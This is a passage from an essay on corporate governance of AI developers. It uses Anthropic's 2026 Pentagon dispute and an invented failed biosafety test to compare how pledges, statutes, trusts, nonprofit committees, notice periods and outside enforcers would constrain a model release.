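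Employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that by February 28, 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI had signed a letter urging their own leaders to refuse similar demands. The signers wrote that the department had considered using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and the signers accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI soon reached its own agreement, which it said included similar limits.

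On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It is less clear whether the ruling ended the sanctions under both laws.

Anthropic kept its commitment, although the four tests would have predicted otherwise. It could have dropped the limits on its own, nobody outside could have forced it to keep them, and giving in would have saved it money and trouble. No public account gives the trust a role in the decision. Anthropic's leaders most likely refused because they believed in the limits and expected to lose the confidence of staff and customers if they gave in. The court protected Anthropic's freedom to refuse the department's terms but did not require it to keep refusing, so a future chief executive could still accept them.

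Some people would not call this a success. Elected governments answer to voters for how they use force and companies do not, so one can reasonably argue that officials should decide which lawful uses to allow. But the dispute shows that protecting a company from its shareholders does little to protect it from a government, and that a company may need a court as well as a determined board.

### Customers mostly ask for better models

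Customers can leave more easily than any other group. By Kahn's figures, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Customers can compare models' performance and read published safety documents, but they cannot see the models developers keep for internal use.

Customers switch developers mainly to get better products. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. A customer who leaves because a new model is late pushes the company to hurry.

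Customers sometimes reward a developer for acting on principle. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps during the Pentagon dispute. But that dispute was easy to follow, whereas most safety decisions are technical and made in private. Large business customers could do more through their contracts. A bank, for example, could insist on prompt notice of serious incidents and a right to cancel if the developer weakened its safety framework.

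### Proposals for a public voice

People who neither work for an AI company nor buy from it have the least leverage. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes several ways to give them and the staff a formal role:

- Worker committees would have a say in decisions that managers now make alone.
- A council of experts and members of the public would advise the company or hold a seat on its board.
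- "Evaluation juries" of specialists would judge how serious a model's test results are.
- An outside organization would hold a "golden share", with the power to stop specific violations of the company's mission.

One of the proposal's models is the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. The proposal acknowledges that employees with large financial rewards may not act in the public interest, the same problem raised in the amoral drift argument.

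A public council would not have that conflict, and a company could create one with familiar legal tools. Anthropic's trust elects four directors through a single share, and a similar share could let a council elect one. That director would lose most contested votes but could learn about problems early, because Delaware law gives every director the right to inspect the company's records. The council would need technical advisers, and the company must not be able to choose the council's members or cut its budget.

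The golden share would be more powerful, and it resembles the authority that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has over releases. To be useful, it would need precisely defined triggers, such as "releasing a model before publishing its test results," which would be easy to judge. Disputes over a trigger as vague as "harming humanity" would be hard to settle.

None of the main developers has given customers or the public a seat of this kind. The table shows the rights each design currently gives each group. It excludes the leverage people can gain by withholding their work, chips or money.

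| | Purpose clause | Supervoting shares | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | Public pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Board must weigh their interests; they cannot sue as employees | No special right; founders can outvote any shares they own | Class E vote in disputes over one director | No vote on directors | SB 53 protects some who report breaches |
| Investors | Can sue with 2% of the stock, or $2 million of it if listed | Can vote if their shares allow it, but cannot outvote the founders | Large, long-term holders can sue the trustees | Two-thirds of votes can remove a director, but not choose a successor | Can sue over some false statements |
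| Compute suppliers | Can sue only as stockholders | No right as suppliers; Class N has no general vote | No right as suppliers | Microsoft can vote as a stockholder on removing directors | No right unless a contract repeats the pledge |
| Governments | No special right to enforce the balance | No right | No known right | Two attorneys general receive notice of major changes and can go to court | California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework |
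| Customers and the public | Board must weigh their interests; they cannot enforce the duty | No right | No right; the trust has no beneficiaries | No right of their own; attorneys general act for them | Can complain to regulators, but have no general right to enforce it |

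## How would each design hold up under the same pressure?

This section uses an invented case because the companies' real crises differ too much for a fair comparison of their designs. A developer has promised in its safety framework not to release any model that fails a test of whether it helps untrained people make biological weapons. Its newest model fails, and a rival released a model with similar abilities a week ago. Adding safeguards and repeating the tests would take 90 days and cost the developer $4 billion. A company like Anthropic could survive that loss, since Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

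### One failed test, six designs

In each row of the table, the developer has made the same promise but has only one device to back it up. The statute works like California's SB 53, the trust like Anthropic's and the nonprofit like OpenAI's.

| Design | Who learns of the failure | Who can stop the release, and how fast | How the company could lawfully change the rule first | What the change costs |
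|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | Safety staff and managers; outsiders only through a leak | The chief executive, the same day | Managers or the board rewrite the framework | Bad press |
| Pledge backed by statute | The same people, and the attorney general if an employee reports it | The chief executive, the same day; the state can only seek a fine later | The same, with publication of the change and the reasons within 30 days | Bad press and a public explanation |
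| PBC purpose clause | Managers, and directors if managers tell them | The board, within days | The same as for a bare pledge; the purpose clause itself needs no change | Bad press |
| Founders' supervoting shares | The founders, if they run the company | The founders, as managers, the same day | The founders' managers or board rewrite the framework | Bad press |
| Trust that elects most directors | Managers, directors if managers tell them, and trustees if they ask | A majority of the board, within days; the trustees only by replacing directors, which could take weeks | The board rewrites the framework after consulting the trustees | The support of at least one director whom the trust elected |
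| Nonprofit parent with a safety committee | Managers, and the committee if managers tell it | The committee, within days | Managers rewrite the framework, probably with the committee's consent | The committee's agreement, since it can halt the release whatever the framework says |

To apply the inequality, suppose outsiders have a 40% chance of finding out if the developer secretly breaks its promise, and that being found out would cost it $6 billion in lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits. Suppose also that openly weakening the promise first would cost $200 million. The gain from releasing now, $G$, is $4 billion.

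With a bare pledge, the expected loss from a secret breach is $2.4 billion, which leaves the developer with an average gain of $1.6 billion. Amending the pledge first would gain it $3.8 billion, so the developer amends the pledge and then releases the model.

The $200 million is a guess, and Anthropic's experience provides only a rough check on it. Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion twelve days before it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. By May they valued it at $965 billion. Nobody could detect a loss of a few billion dollars in a rise that large, but dropping the promise clearly did not scare investors away.

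A statute would help outsiders detect a breach, mainly by protecting employees who report one. If the chance of detection rose to 70%, the expected loss would be $4.2 billion, and a secret breach would no longer be profitable. A fine of $1 million would hardly affect this result. But the developer would still gain $3.8 billion by amending its promise. The statute would therefore lead the developer to weaken its promise openly instead of breaking it secretly, and the developer would release the model in either case.

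With a purpose clause, the figures are almost the same as for the bare pledge, because a board can release the model without breaching its duty to balance competing interests. The clause protects directors who choose to wait, but Weiss points out that a start-up can already protect them by having its investors agree not to sue.

Founders with supervoting shares can wait without fear of losing a stockholder vote. If their stakes were like those of Anthropic's founders, each would bear about $57 million of the $4 billion loss, or $11 million after giving away 80% of their shares. These are small sums for billionaires, so the founders' beliefs about the danger and the rival would probably matter more than the money.

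### When somebody else has to agree

The inequality works less well for the trust and the nonprofit, because managers cannot simply pay to change the rule. The change is cheap if the overseers agree and impossible if they refuse. A more useful calculation multiplies the chance $r$ that the overseers hear of the failure in time by the chance $w$ that they then choose to wait:

$$\text{chance of stopping the release}=r\times w.$$

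If the trust's directors have a 50% chance of hearing about the release in time and, if they do, a 60% chance of voting to wait, they would stop it 30% of the time. A nonprofit's committee with the same chance of hearing in time and an 80% chance of choosing to wait would stop it 40% of the time.

The committee gets the higher figure because OpenAI's directors have to ignore profit in safety decisions. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's trust has the same three aims as the company, including stockholders' financial interests, so its trustees never have to ignore profit. But OpenAI's nonprofit owns a large stake in the company, which could make the committee less willing to wait than these figures imply. The committee has formally delayed two models, though outsiders don't know whether either delay was expensive.

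Both designs depend heavily on $r$. If safety staff had to send every failed test directly to the overseers, and $r$ rose to 95%, the trust would stop the release 57% of the time and the committee 76% of the time. That rule would help more than replacing the trust with a committee.

### Which assumptions change the result

The bare pledge fails even if the delay is much cheaper. A 20-day delay would cost about $0.9 billion at the same daily rate. The developer would then lose money by secretly breaching the pledge, but would still save money by amending it for $200 million.

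A promise can also lower $G$ before anyone runs the test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to make developers work on safeguards more urgently. Managers have less reason to prepare if they expect to rewrite the rule. If the invented developer had believed its rule would hold, it might have built most of the safeguards in advance and needed 20 days instead of 90.

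The case also makes formal structures look more effective than they often would be in practice, because a failed test is a clear event that somebody can report. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argues that OpenAI's structure "fires on the wrong triggers". He worries about commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint, government demands, and executives who act alone. For example, managers under pressure to launch might shorten the testing period, so the model never fails a test.

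Goldblatt attributes Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon in 2026 to its leaders' conviction, reasoning that OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but did not visibly resist. This is fair evidence that leaders matter, but weaker evidence about the power of OpenAI's committee over releases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether it did.

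### Combining the designs

A trust and a safety framework can each supply what the other lacks. The trust chooses directors, but its published terms include no rule for how they should respond to a failed test. The framework has such a rule, which a board without independent directors can easily rewrite.

Anthropic has begun to combine the two. If its decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, both the board and the trust must approve its Risk Report. That would be the obvious argument in the invented case, so the trustees would have a specific approval to withhold. GovAI adds that the reports let Anthropic tell the public that the risk from the whole industry is too high, even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning might help a government to act, but Anthropic would still release the model.

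Suppose the trust's directors must receive every failed test and vote publicly before the company can release the model. They now learn of a failure in time in 95% of cases. When they do, they choose to wait 80% of the time instead of 60%, because a director who votes for release has to defend breaking a written promise. The chance of stopping the release is 76%, compared with 30% for the trust alone.

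The founders could undo most of this. If they wanted to release the model and persuaded enough directors that $w$ fell from 80% to 30%, the chance of stopping the release would fall to about 29%, slightly lower than with the trust and no rule. At Anthropic, the founders could also try to keep a friendly director in the seat that employees have a say in filling. But if the founders wanted to wait, their votes would protect the trust's directors from angry investors, and their authority would help keep staff from leaving.

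### Would the delay only help the rival?

Fried and Reiter doubt that overseers at one or two companies do society much good, because "unguarded" companies will rush to take the business that the careful ones turn down. In the invented case, anyone who wants to misuse AI can already try the rival's model.

The value of waiting depends on how much danger the developer's model would add. Suppose the rival's model creates a 1% chance of a serious attack over the 90 days, and releasing the developer's model too would raise that to 1.3%. Waiting then lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the delay prevents $300 million of harm on average, less than the $4 billion it costs. If an attack would do $2 trillion of damage, for example by starting a pandemic, the delay prevents $6 billion of harm on average, more than it costs.

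However, the $4 billion is the developer's loss, and society loses much less. Customers who switch to the rival still get a useful model, so most of the money only changes hands. If the real cost to society were $500 million, waiting would be worthwhile for any attack that would do more than

$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{0.003}\approx\$167\text{ billion}$$

of damage.

The rival may still use its extra revenue to build more dangerous models. A single 90-day delay probably would not decide which company leads the industry, but a delay for every new model might. Supporters of such commitments saw this problem early. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a warning from an earlier description of these commitments that they "could be too hard to enforce across the board".

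Other companies may not follow a careful developer's example. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI and founded AI companies, but neither company adopted independent overseers with power over investors (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

A law that set the same test for every developer would answer the objection best. A developer acting alone could instead add an exception to its commitment for cases where a rival has released an equally dangerous model. It could let an outside evaluator decide whether the exception applies, because managers who would lose $4 billion by waiting have a strong incentive to conclude that the two models are equally dangerous. If the evaluator took two weeks to compare them, the delay would cost the developer about $600 million.

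### What if the test is wrong?

A model might fail because it writes convincing instructions that would never work in a laboratory. The developer would then lose $4 billion and protect nobody. Let $f$ be the chance that a failed test is a false alarm, and $H$ the average harm from releasing the model if the alarm is real. Counting the developer's whole loss as a cost to society, the delay is worthwhile if

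$$(1-f)H>\$4\text{ billion}.$$

$H$ has to exceed $8 billion if half of all failures are false alarms, and $40 billion if nine in ten are. A company should therefore be more willing to bind itself to a test that experts have checked carefully than to one its staff wrote recently.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Such goals would spare the developer a pointless delay, but they would also let it avoid a useful one.

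Overseers can be wrong too. Fried and Reiter argue that the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's and the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman each hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank, and Altman returned while several safety-minded researchers left. If a committee blocked the hypothetical model without convincing the staff, the company might likewise lose its best engineers to the rival.

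Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors remove the overseers. They expect that investors would not use this power if humanity were really at risk. But investors do not normally see a model's test results, and the danger would look ordinary if a similar model were already on sale. Investors could therefore easily remove overseers who were right about the danger.

A narrower exception would be safer. The overseers could waive the rule only if outside experts found a serious flaw in the test, and they would have to publish their reasons. If the experts needed ten days, a false alarm would cost the developer about $440 million instead of $4 billion. The rule would still apply to the next model, and nobody would have to dismiss the overseers to correct one mistake.

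### Notice before weakening a rule

A notice period makes a developer wait before it can use a weaker rule. At $4 billion for 90 days, each day costs about $44 million. If the notice period is $n$ days, the cost of changing the rule first is

$$A=\$200\text{ million}+n\times\frac{\$4\text{ billion}}{90}.$$

The table applies this formula to some existing notice periods. Of these, only SB 53's rule on publication covers changes to a safety framework.

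| Notice | Where a company or law uses it | Cost of changing the rule first | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SB 53, which allows publication up to 30 days after a change | $0.2 billion | Gains $3.8 billion |
| 5 days | Anthropic's notice to its trust of certain major transactions, in the charter that Fried and Reiter read | $0.4 billion | Gains $3.6 billion |
| 21 days | OpenAI's nonprofit, before it consents to a new mission for the company | $1.1 billion | Gains $2.9 billion |
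| 90 days | No known example at an AI developer | $4.2 billion | Loses $0.2 billion |

The notice period has to be about as long as the delay the rule would cause. With 90 days' notice and the statute, the developer would lose money whether it withdrew the promise openly or broke it secretly, so the promise binds. Without the statute, the developer would still gain by breaking the promise secretly.

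The developer could try to avoid the wait by giving notice as soon as it suspected the model would fail. Doing so would at least warn the public, and officials could ask why the company wanted a weaker rule. The notice requirement would also have to apply to its own repeal, or the board could delete it and weaken the test on the same day. A law or a contract with an outside party would prevent this better than another provision in the framework.

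### Publishing the agreements

Publishing the documents that define the overseers' powers would take very little effort, and an earlier version of Anthropic's charter shows why it matters. That version could require either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders to approve certain decisions. The trust elects four of seven directors, or 57%, which is below that threshold. The list of decisions was in an unpublished agreement, so outsiders could not tell which ones the trust's majority could make alone. loops found that the September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, but thinks an unpublished agreement probably still gives that director some powers.

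Not For Private Gain proposes that OpenAI publish the contract language that defines "safety and security" and the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. In the invented case, employees could then see whether the committee had a right to decide and whether managers had kept the decision from it. Publication would give no one new power to stop the release, so it works best alongside the other repairs.

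### A named outside enforcer

A developer could sign a contract that lets a named outsider, such as a university institute, ask an arbitrator to halt a release that breaks a safety rule. The contract should also require the outsider's consent to any change to the rule. An arbitrator who had to decide within a week would be much more useful than a court that took a year.

The contract could instead require the developer to pay $5 billion to charity if it broke the rule. With a bare pledge and a 40% chance of detection, the expected loss would rise from $2.4 billion to $4.4 billion, which would be enough to deter a secret breach. But American courts often refuse to enforce a payment set to punish a breach rather than to match the estimated damage, so a right to halt the release would be more reliable.

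The enforcer would need the test results, enough money to act, and the ability to resist pressure to consent. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult. Requiring the enforcer to publish any waiver before it takes effect would make it harder to concede quietly.

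When Anthropic introduced its first policy in 2023, it compared the policy to safety testing in the car and aviation industries, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But an aircraft maker cannot rewrite the government's safety standards when a new aircraft fails them. An outside enforcer would make the policy more like safety testing in those industries.

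### Staff for the overseers

Part-time overseers need staff who can find a failed test and judge whether it matters. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives its trust a modest budget for expenses, while OpenAI's nonprofit appears to have no oversight staff. Not For Private Gain notes that directors who serve on both OpenAI boards receive their yearly training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

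Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, less than the cost of half a day of the hypothetical delay. If they raised the committee's chance of hearing about the failure from 50% to 80%, its chance of stopping the release would rise from 40% to 64%. The overseers should hire the specialists themselves, with a budget fixed several years ahead so that managers cannot cut it after an unwelcome report. The specialists would also need direct access to test results and engineers, since they could do little with a summary written by managers.
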